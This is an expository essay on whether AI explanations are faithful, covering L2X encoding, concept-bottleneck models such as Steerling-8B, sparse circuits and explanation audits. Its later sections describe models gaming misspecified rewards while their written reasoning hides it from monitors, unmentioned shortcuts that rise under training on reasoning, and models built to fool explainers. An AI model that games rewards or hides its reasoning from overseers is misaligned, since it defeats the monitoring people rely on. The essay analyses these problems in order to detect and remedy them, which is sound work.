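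Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) report an extreme case in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. A method called L2X trained a selector to pick a single pixel from each image of a handwritten digit, and its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits. The researchers checked this result with a method they call EVAL-X. They trained a separate network on digits with random pixels hidden, so it could not learn any code in the selector's choice of pixel. Given the pixels L2X had chosen, this network identified only 11.4% of the digits, roughly the same as guessing.

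Jethani and colleagues also proved that training can favour such codes. Suppose the input fully determines the answer, there are at least as many features as possible answers, and training penalises each selected feature. The best solution then selects at most one feature, because that feature's position is enough to identify the answer.

A selector can also omit a feature that determined which others mattered. Jethani and colleagues give the example of patients with chest pain. If a blood test shows a high level of troponin, a sign of heart damage, a heart scan is the best guide to their risk of dying. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector could use the troponin level to decide which image to pass on, but leave troponin out of the explanation. In artificial data with a feature that played the same role, L2X selected that feature only 24% to 62% of the time,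 although it mattered in every case.

Their fix, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections so that it can't learn a code. In the artificial data, REAL-X always selected the deciding feature. On the digits, its accuracy was 93.8%, or 86.7% under the separate check. A network that saw every pixel reached 97.8%. Two radiologists ranked REAL-X's selections from chest X-rays well above those of three other methods, although this mainly shows that the selections were plausible.

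Even the separate check, EVAL-X, can miss a code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) made explanations for film reviews using no information from the model except its predicted labels. Ten-word explanations scored 83.7% on EVAL-X, high enough to avoid detection. Puli and colleagues proved that none of three methods ranks honest explanations above encoding ones: EVAL-X, ROAR, and retraining a classifier on the selected words, as Jain and colleagues did. They developed another score, STRIPE-X, that does. They used it to find encoding in a language model's explanations of film reviews, even though, according to the published version of their paper, the prompt had asked for explanations that didn't encode.

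### Testing after training

All these explanations cite something that did affect the answer, but people's interpretation of it is wrong or incomplete. Designers can't rule this out just by making the cited part necessary to the computation, so they also have to test the finished model in a way that suits its design.

| Built-in explanation | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Named concepts | Replace the scores with the true values | The answers get worse |
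| Prototypes | Change the image in ways people barely notice | The match scores change a lot |
| Selected words | Keep the selected words and change the others | The answer changes |

Tests like these are often easier to run on models with built-in explanations, since researchers already know which part to change. For concept bottlenecks, they can usually compare against true concept values, because training required them. If the last step is a weighted sum, as in Guide Labs' language model, they can calculate exactly how a change should affect the output.

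Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs report that concepts matched their labels more closely as they trained models with more computing power, so larger models won't necessarily have less meaningful concepts. But an average improvement doesn't show that any particular concept matches its label.

Changing a concept won't always reveal leakage either. In Guide Labs' example, a "sports" concept also carries information about gender. Developers can check for this by training a small classifier to guess gender from the "sports" score, then comparing its accuracy with that of a classifier given only the true sports labels. Higher accuracy from the score suggests leakage. This is more worrying than a positive result from probing an ordinary network, because the score is part of the model's computation, so any extra information in it can affect the answer.

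## What built-in explanations cost in capability

Researchers have long suspected that models with built-in explanations give worse answers, because readable models are usually simple, and simple models can represent fewer patterns. Rudin denies that there is a general trade-off between readability and accuracy for tables of records, such as criminal histories and loan applications. The best-known evidence is the three-rule model that predicts rearrests about as well as COMPAS. Rudin also argues that people who can read a model notice its mistakes, and that correcting those mistakes can make the next version more accurate.

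### Why a simple model may be good enough

Rudin's more general argument concerns the Rashomon set, which takes its name from a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. It contains every model that fits a dataset almost as well as the best one:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon = \{\, f : L(f) \le L^* + \varepsilon \,\}.$$

Here $L(f)$ is how badly model $f$ predicts, $L^*$ is the lowest value that any model achieves, and $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance. Rudin argues that if the set is large and varied, it probably contains at least one model simple enough to read. The simple rule "approve anyone in the favoured postcode" makes the same decision as the lender's formula for all four kinds of applicant, so it belongs to the set even when the tolerance is zero.

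The set is likely to be large when the outcome depends on things that the data leave out. Whether police arrest someone again depends partly on what happens to that person after release, which no model can infer from a list of past crimes. Once a simple model captures the few strong patterns, a complex one can add little. Madsen and colleagues at Guide Labs cite Semenova and others (2022), who found that the sets are large in practice and contain models with very different structures. But a large set may not contain a readable model, and if it does, someone still has to find it. The argument is a good reason to try a simple model first, but it doesn't prove that one will work.

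Interpretable models have more difficulty with images and text, partly because single pixels mean nothing to a reader and partly because the input contains much more of the information needed for the answer. A clear photograph of a bird is usually enough to identify its species, so a complex model can keep finding useful patterns long after a simple one has stopped. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird classifier, for example, did far better when it could use unnamed activations as well as named concepts. Language models keep predicting text better as developers make them larger, so small, readable ones fall far outside the Rashomon set, the group of models that perform nearly as well as the best one. Any interpretable language models in the set are probably large networks with some readable structure inside.

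### Removing most of the connections

One way to get such structure is to give the network fewer connections. A network's weights are the numbers that determine how strongly one part affects another, and an ordinary language model uses nearly all of them. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI models in which most weights are zero. The researchers started with a full network and, after every training step, kept only the largest weights in each part and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number of weights they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained nonzero.

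The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right mark to close a quotation. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do it with everything else frozen at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Disabling only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

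The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another shows whether the mark is single or double. A later part of the network uses the first signal to find the mark and the second to copy its type.

Another circuit decides how many brackets are needed to close a list. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so the researchers expected a very long list to dilute the average. The full model did fail on long lists inside other lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers used it to predict a mistake that nobody had been looking for.

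A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as an ordinary model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Better training methods might reduce the gap, but AI chips limit how far, because they get their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers and are inefficient when the useful numbers are scattered among zeros. Gao and colleagues think these models are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities. They hope to build a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and look for the same circuits in stronger systems.

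They also found that removing more weights from a model of fixed size made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Widening the network while keeping the same number of nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But so far they have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Researchers also have to work out the explanations themselves. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. On harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many of the surviving weights make sense individually, which isn't true of ordinary models. That could eventually let researchers explain a sparse model without choosing a task first.

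### What Steerling-8B needed before training

Guide Labs' Steerling-8B keeps the usual dense network and adds a concept layer just before the output. The company trained it on 1.2 trillion tokens, then on another 150 billion with more mathematics and code. The concept layer makes up 4% of the parameters, but making the labels also took work.

Madsen and colleagues had a language model attach about 500 million short tags to 44 million passages. They grouped the tags into a library of named concepts and trained a smaller model to recognise those concepts. That model then labelled about 11 billion passages. A developer who wanted different concepts would have to repeat much of this work.

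The 4% also depends on the number of concepts. Each named concept needs two lists of 4,096 numbers, one to detect it and one to represent its effect, so the 33,732 named concepts use about 276 million parameters. The whole layer would be under 1% of a frontier model's parameters if the list of concepts stayed the same, but Guide Labs hopes to have millions eventually. At Steerling-8B's width, a million named concepts would add about 8 billion parameters, as many as the whole model has now, unless the company compressed them as it already does the unnamed ones.

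### Scaling with and without concepts

Comparing similar models with and without the layer is the most direct way to measure its cost. Madsen and colleagues did this for two kinds of language model: one that writes a token at a time, as most chatbots do, and a diffusion model like Steerling-8B, which fills in masked tokens. They chose four computing budgets for each version and trained four to six sizes of model within each budget. A larger model had to learn from less text, so every budget had a best size. They then fitted a curve to the losses of the best models,

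$$L^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha},$$

where $C$ is the number of operations used in training and a more negative $\alpha$ means faster improvement. The table converts each $\alpha$ into the fall in loss from ten times as much computing.

| Model | Budgets, in operations | Fall in loss for ten times the computing |
|---|---|---|
| One token at a time, plain | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | 12.9% |
| One token at a time, with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 14.9% |
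| Diffusion, plain | 6 × 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ | 11.5% |
| Diffusion, with concepts | 10¹⁹ to 3.1 × 10²⁰ | 15.3% |

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the layer reduces capability by a small, fixed amount that doesn't grow with scale. Taken literally, these curves mean that models with concepts would eventually overtake plain ones, but they don't claim this. They think the improvement with scale looks too steep because the long list of concepts held back the smallest models, where the layer could make up 89% of the parameters.

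Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) had already called the cost a "fixed tax" in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. They trained plain and concept versions of a model at three sizes, and the two versions' average scores on five benchmarks were almost the same.

The results are evidence against the penalty growing quickly. Guide Labs describes the experiments as covering three orders of magnitude of computing, but the budgets for plain and concept models overlap only between 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ operations, a factor of ten. Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² operations, 760 times the largest budget for a plain model.

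The curve for concept models extrapolated fairly well. A version that allows for a minimum possible loss predicted a loss of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual loss was 2.72. This shows that concept models improve predictably, but not how much better a plain model would have been. Measuring that would require a plain model of the same size, trained on the same text.

Small experiments can also miss problems that appear later. Guide Labs tested a schedule for masking words on a much smaller model and saw no harm. In the full run, the schedule eventually hid so much text that Steerling-8B lost about a quarter of its best score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Its named and unnamed concepts also began to carry overlapping information, which the small experiments hadn't shown. Training on the extra 150 billion tokens, partly to repair these problems, raised the MMLU score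 from 29.8% to 46.4% and reduced the measure of overlap by 19%.

The comparisons also don't measure any capability lost by choosing diffusion. Guide Labs chose it partly because training on masked words makes missing words familiar to the model, so any such loss would be partly due to building in explanations of which words in a prompt mattered. The experiments can't show whether the choice helped or hurt, because the losses of the two kinds of model aren't directly comparable.

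### What goes through the residual

That the concept layer reduces capability only slightly is less surprising given that the residual passes on whatever the concepts leave out, so no information is lost. A harder test is whether the model still performs well without the residual.

Madsen and colleagues trained a model with about 1.5 billion parameters with and without a residual. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a short description, the version without the residual levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with it. The version without the residual also predicted text worse throughout training. They judged the loss of capability too large and kept the residual.

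Other results from the same company look better. Ismail and colleagues found only a small gap between the 2025 models, which had no residual, and plain models. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model's February release announcement, reports that removing the residual after training makes little difference on several benchmarks. The newer design compresses its unnamed concepts, which may make the model rely more on the residual. Multiple-choice benchmarks may also fail to detect a loss of capability, because the model only has to rank a few answers. Until someone explains the difference, it would be unwise to assume that the residual is dispensable.

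In the finished base model, 87.6% of each prediction passes through concepts on average and the rest through the residual. That figure counts the unnamed concepts, and there are three of those for every named one. The measure also ignores whether contributions are positive or negative:

$$\text{share} = \frac{|K| + |U|}{|K| + |U| + |R|},$$

where $K$, $U$ and $R$ are the contributions of the named concepts, the unnamed concepts and the residual. Suppose that $K$ is 5, $U$ is −4 and $R$ is 0.5. The share is 9 out of 9.5, or 95%, but the score is only 1.5, and the residual supplies a third of it. In a close decision between two words, a small residual could determine which one the model chooses.

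People may still be able to interpret the unnamed concepts. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* explains that the company works out what each concept represents after training by looking at which words it promotes. But this is a post-hoc interpretation and needs the same checks as any other.

Sending more of the prediction through concepts doesn't necessarily improve the explanation, because information can also leak into concepts whose names don't describe it. When Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B to follow instructions, the share of the prediction passing through concepts rose to 89.3%, but the measure of overlap between named and unnamed concepts also rose, from 1.5 to 2.9. Madsen and colleagues don't know why.

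### Steerling-8B against other small models

Guide Labs compared the base model with six open models of similar size, which took 2 to 16 times as much computing to train. It reports that Steerling-8B's average score is within about 10% of theirs. The last column of the table is calculated from the published scores and leaves out GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Average of seven tests | GSM8K | Average of the other six |
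|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 44.4 | 52.9 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 13.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 17.4 | 54.6 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 48.7 | 61.9 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | 46.4 | 62.8 |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 70.3 | 60.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 67.5 | 67.3 |

Steerling-8B beats LLaMA2 and DeepSeek on average only because of its score on GSM8K, a math test. Guide Labs added mathematics to the last 150 billion tokens of training, which raised that score from 14.0 to 44.4. The version trained to follow instructions falls further behind its comparison models. It averages 33.6 on a different set of six tests, while the five comparison models average 45.4 and LLaMA3 averages 55.4.

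The other models had more computing power and different training data, so these gaps don't measure how much capability the concept layer takes away. A plain model trained like Steerling-8B might also have trailed most of them. The table does show that an 8-billion-parameter model with a concept layer can be useful, which was uncertain before anyone had built one.

These measurements come from a company that builds such models and serves Steerling-8B through its own product, although it has released the base model's weights so that others can test it. In *Steerling-8B*, a discussion on the forum GreaterWrong, an outside commenter worries, without presenting a test, that training concept scores to match labels could make a model look interpretable when the concepts have no effect on its decisions. Changing a concept at the last step of the computation does change the score, which partly answers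 this concern. But the layers before the concept layer may already have effectively determined the answer, and the named concepts could then describe that answer without showing how the network computed it.

### Larger models and finished models

The scaling curves support trying a concept layer in larger models, but they don't show that frontier models could explain themselves in words with almost no loss of capability. A model trained with 10²⁵ operations, a scale leading developers reached years ago, would take about 130 times as much computing as Steerling-8B. Guide Labs' training also ends with imitating good answers to instructions, while leading developers then reward models for succeeding at tasks. Those rewards could change how a model uses its concepts, which these experiments don't test.

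Madsen and colleagues think their approach can also work when developers fine-tune an existing model, but with weaker guarantees, because the model's internal representations have already formed. How much this matters depends on the explanation. Fine-tuning was enough to adapt RoBERTa to missing words. Making a finished model base its predictions on thousands of named concepts is much harder, and adding a concept layer doesn't achieve this if the predictions still depend mostly on the residual.

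Gao and colleagues propose training a sparse model alongside the finished model, which is left unchanged. Components called bridges translate each model's activations into the other's at every stage. In one test, the researchers changed the sparse model's signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, then translated the change into a small ordinary model. That model became much more likely to close the quotation with a single mark. A similar test with colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. The sparse model's explanation applies to the original only where the two match, and training it takes a lot of computing. The researchers therefore suggest using the method on narrow but important behaviour, such as deception, instead of trying to explain everything a frontier model does.

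## What changes when someone gains from a false explanation

Researchers designed ROAR, the scrambling test and most other checks on explanations to catch accidental errors. But a lender may prefer a wrong explanation. If it refuses people because of their postcode, and postcode is closely linked to race, the true explanation could become evidence in a discrimination case. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) point out in *ExpProof* that a lender in this position gains from an explanation that nobody can contest. Researchers have built models whose post-hoc explanations conceal the features they use, which shows that the risk is real. Training can cause a similar problem unintentionally, if it rewards a model more when its written reasoning looks innocent.

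### Catching a model that behaves differently when explained

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for models that behave differently when someone is explaining them. Their auditor can't see inside the model, but can send it cases and read its decisions. The auditor first collects decisions on real cases, then runs LIME or SHAP and records the decisions on the altered cases that these methods create. An honest model should usually treat an altered case like the real ones it most resembles. The auditor therefore finds each altered case's nearest real neighbours and computes

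$$\text{score} = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{other}} + d_{\text{same}}},$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ is the typical distance to neighbours that got the same decision and $d_{\text{other}}$ is the distance to those that got the opposite one. Suppose the model approves an altered applicant whose approved neighbours are at distance 4 and whose refused neighbours are at distance 1. The score is 0.2, which is suspiciously low. One low score proves little, so the auditor compares the scores of all the altered cases with those of real cases held back for the purpose. A large gap suggests deception.

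Carmichael and Scheirer tried this on the COMPAS data, German credit records and US crime statistics. The gap was at least 0.12 for every dishonest model. With SHAP, it was never above zero for an honest model, which made the dishonest ones easy to identify. With LIME, one honest model reached 0.11, so the auditor would have to set the threshold between 0.11 and 0.12. Even honest models make odd decisions about LIME's altered cases, because those cases are less realistic. The researchers worked out these thresholds knowing which models were dishonest, information a real auditor wouldn't have.

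The auditor also needs realistic cases, which can be expensive to collect, and has to send the model many queries, which a company could charge for or notice. The experiments didn't include a model that deceives only occasionally. Customers usually can't run LIME on a lender's model, so they get only the explanation the lender sends them.

### How many decisions an outsider would need

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask what a regulator or a group of customers could learn by pooling those explanations. Their auditor sees a random sample of cases, with the model's decision and the accompanying explanation for each, but can't choose the cases or run the model. Each explanation consists of a simple rule and a region, the group of cases the rule is supposed to cover.

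If the lender says it refuses everyone with a low income, an auditor can disprove the rule by finding one low earner from the favoured postcode whom the lender approved. But the lender could limit the rule to applicants of the same age, in the same job and with the same number of children as the refused applicant. The narrower rule might be just as false, but the auditor may never find anyone else it covers.

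Let $\lambda$ be the smallest share of the population that any of the explanations covers. An auditor needs about $10/\lambda$ cases to find ten other people covered by an explanation with that share. That is 10,000 cases if the explanation covers one person in a thousand, and 10 million if it covers one in a million. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg proved that, in general, the auditor can't get by with far fewer cases by combining weak evidence from many explanations. For any method of auditing, there is some model and some set of explanations for which the number of cases has to grow almost in proportion to $1/\lambda$. With fewer, at least a third of the time the auditor misjudges how many of the explanations are bad. They also give a method that succeeds with a number of cases roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, so the main obstacle is how small a share of the population an explanation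 covers.

This is a worst-case result, and some models will be easier to audit. But explanations can cover extremely few cases. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an artificial example with $d$ features, in which an explanation gives each feature a weight. For a third of the cases, any such explanation is either wrong about at least a sixth of its region or covers no more than $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With 20 features, that maximum is about one person in 1.2 billion. They expect heatmaps for photographs to cover similarly few cases, but when the data are a small table, rules from Anchors can cover enough people to be checked.

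An explanation can also pass this audit and still mislead. For example, "we approve well-paid applicants" would pass if nearly all of those applicants lived in the favoured postcode, even though approval actually depended on the postcode.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that customers and campaign groups can't do this job in such settings, and that an independent auditor needs more access, such as to the model's full specification or its training data. An auditor with a working copy of the model could invent a hundred people covered by one explanation and run the model on all of them, instead of waiting for real applicants it covers. Some of the invented people might be unlike those the model was trained on.

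### Proving which model produced the explanation

Access to a copy of the lender's model helps only if the lender uses the same model for its real decisions. Yadav and colleagues address this with cryptography that also lets the lender keep its model secret.

1. Before it takes any applications, the lender publishes a commitment, a string of characters that fixes the model's weights without revealing them.
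2. For each applicant, the lender sends the decision, an explanation from LIME and a zero-knowledge proof. The proof shows that LIME really does give this explanation for the committed model, and reveals nothing more about the weights.
3. The applicant's computer checks the proof.

LIME generates altered copies of the input at random, so a lender could rerun it until it produced a flattering explanation. ExpProof prevents this by generating the copies from two random numbers, one from the lender and one from the applicant.

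Creating a proof for standard LIME took at most about a minute and a half, and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. But the neural networks in these tests had only two layers of 16 units each, so these times are weak evidence of how long large models would take.

The proof shows where an explanation came from, but not that it is faithful. If LIME describes the model badly, the proof is still valid. Yadav and colleagues also acknowledge that a company could train the model itself to produce innocent-looking explanations, and those proofs would be valid too. Carmichael and Scheirer's test might catch some of these models. The two methods could work together, since a commitment stops the lender from switching to another model after the audit.

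### When training rewards innocent-looking reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning, training can create pressure towards a false explanation. Language models sometimes learn shortcuts, ways of earning a reward without doing the task as intended, and developers use judge models to look for signs of this in the reasoning. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Yan and Hewitt, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI that penalising a model when the judge finds such signs can make the reasoning less useful for detecting misbehaviour.

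Google has since measured an effect like this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduces the company's approach to safety for that model, and the model's safety report estimates what happens when training acts directly on written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results, which come from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where training didn't act directly on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that training on the reasoning caused the change.

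Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that this number also rose by 26%. Unmentioned shortcuts would then have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell from 89 to 80. The reasoning would still have mentioned most of the shortcuts. But a developer who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half when it had grown.

A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and training will reinforce whichever the model happens to do. A detector therefore becomes less useful once developers train models against it. Google's safety report, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Gemini 4 Argon*, says the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal.

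That may not be enough. Yan and Hewitt trained models with rewards that depended only on the final output, not the reasoning, but that contradicted the instructions.

| What the prompt asked for | What the reward favoured | How often the trained models did it |
|---|---|---|
| An answer within a word limit | An answer over the limit | 100% |
| Fair scores for two equally good responses | A higher score for the one by Gemini | 93–100% |
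| Code that passes every test | Code that passes some tests and fails others | 59–67% |

A judge model that read the prompt and the reasoning, but not the output, flagged only 18% of the cases where the trained model had followed the reward instead of the instructions. Some answers were three times the permitted length, although the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit. Yan and Hewitt suggest that models mainly reason about what the prompt says, while training changes what they do. The rewards in their experiments contradicted the instructions much more directly than most real rewards would. Counting the words would have exposed the long answers, but the biased scores would be harder to notice one at a time.

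They also found a partial remedy. They gave a language model examples of outputs that had earned high and low rewards, asked it to guess what was being rewarded, and put the guess into the prompt during training. The models' reasoning then referred to the real reward more openly, with statements such as "We need to produce buggy solution", and the judge's scores rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. Training models beforehand to acknowledge the influence of hints can also help. Turpin, Arditi and colleagues report in *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning* that this training reduced undetected shortcuts from 88% of responses to 6%.

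Most models seem to be bad at disguising their reasoning on purpose. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* reports that researchers gave more than 13 models tasks such as answering a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in their reasoning, and most succeeded less than 10% of the time. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is much better at this. These results are only partly reassuring, because a model that can't avoid a word when asked might still stop using it after thousands of rounds of training that penalise it.

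### What European law requires

If the law punished false explanations, companies would have less to gain from giving them. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, and an Austrian case tested what that means. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) adds that her credit score was good, so she had good reason to ask how the company had reached its decision.

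According to its press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that a company must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person assessed can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending them the algorithm isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested telling people how far different data would have changed the result. If the company says the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person can see.

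The words "actually applied" come close to requiring faithfulness. "Income too low" would fail, because the lender's rule didn't refuse anyone for low income. But the press release sets no standard for an explanation's accuracy and gives no method for checking it, although the judgment itself, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), lists verifying the information's accuracy among its subjects. The court's suggestion about different data also allows selective explanations. The lender could tell the refused applicant, "We would have approved you if you had earned more and lived elsewhere." That is true if "elsewhere" means the favoured postcode, but the higher income would have made no difference. The rule on trade secrets may help more, since it can give an outsider the kind of access that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg say an auditor needs.

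Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that seriously affect people and rely on certain high-risk systems, even if a human made the final choice. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) confirms that systems that judge people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. Article 86 doesn't mention faithfulness or require explanations to be tested. The duty to explain falls on the organisation that uses the system, which may have bought it and know little about how it works.

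It isn't clear whether people can already use this right. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that a recent amendment postponed the obligations for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for some products. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, lists the postponed requirements as Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which suggests that it wasn't postponed. But it depends on which systems are classified as high-risk, and the rules for that classification were postponed.

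### Who names the concepts

Built-in explanations give the lender fewer ways to mislead. The lender can no longer choose the post-hoc method, baseline or random samples that give the most flattering result. If it publishes a formula that uses plain facts such as income and postcode, there is little left to manipulate. But if the formula uses concepts computed by a network, the lender can still choose what to call them.

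Suppose the lender switches to a concept bottleneck with the formula $s = i + 3c$, where $c$ is a concept called "financial stability". In practice, the network sets $c$ to 1 for anyone in the favoured postcode and 0 for everyone else. The refusal letter now gives "financial stability too low" as the reason. If an auditor raises $c$ from 0 to 1, the decision changes to an approval, as the letter implies. The explanation is correct except for the concept's name, and a cryptographic proof could confirm that it came from the committed model.

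The lender could also leave the concept unnamed and let the postcode influence the decision through the residual. That is easier to spot than a misleading name, and a regulator could limit how much of the score comes from unnamed sources. A misleading name needs a different test. The auditor can change only the postcode on an application and see whether "financial stability" changes with it. They can also have independent people judge the finances of a sample of applicants and compare their judgments with the model's scores. The lender shouldn't see the sample beforehand, because it could train the model to give the right scores for those applicants and leave the rest unchanged.

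The Court of Justice's ruling may also help, because it requires companies to explain how they used a person's data. A lender that wrote only "financial stability too low" would probably also have to disclose that it inferred this from the applicant's postcode.
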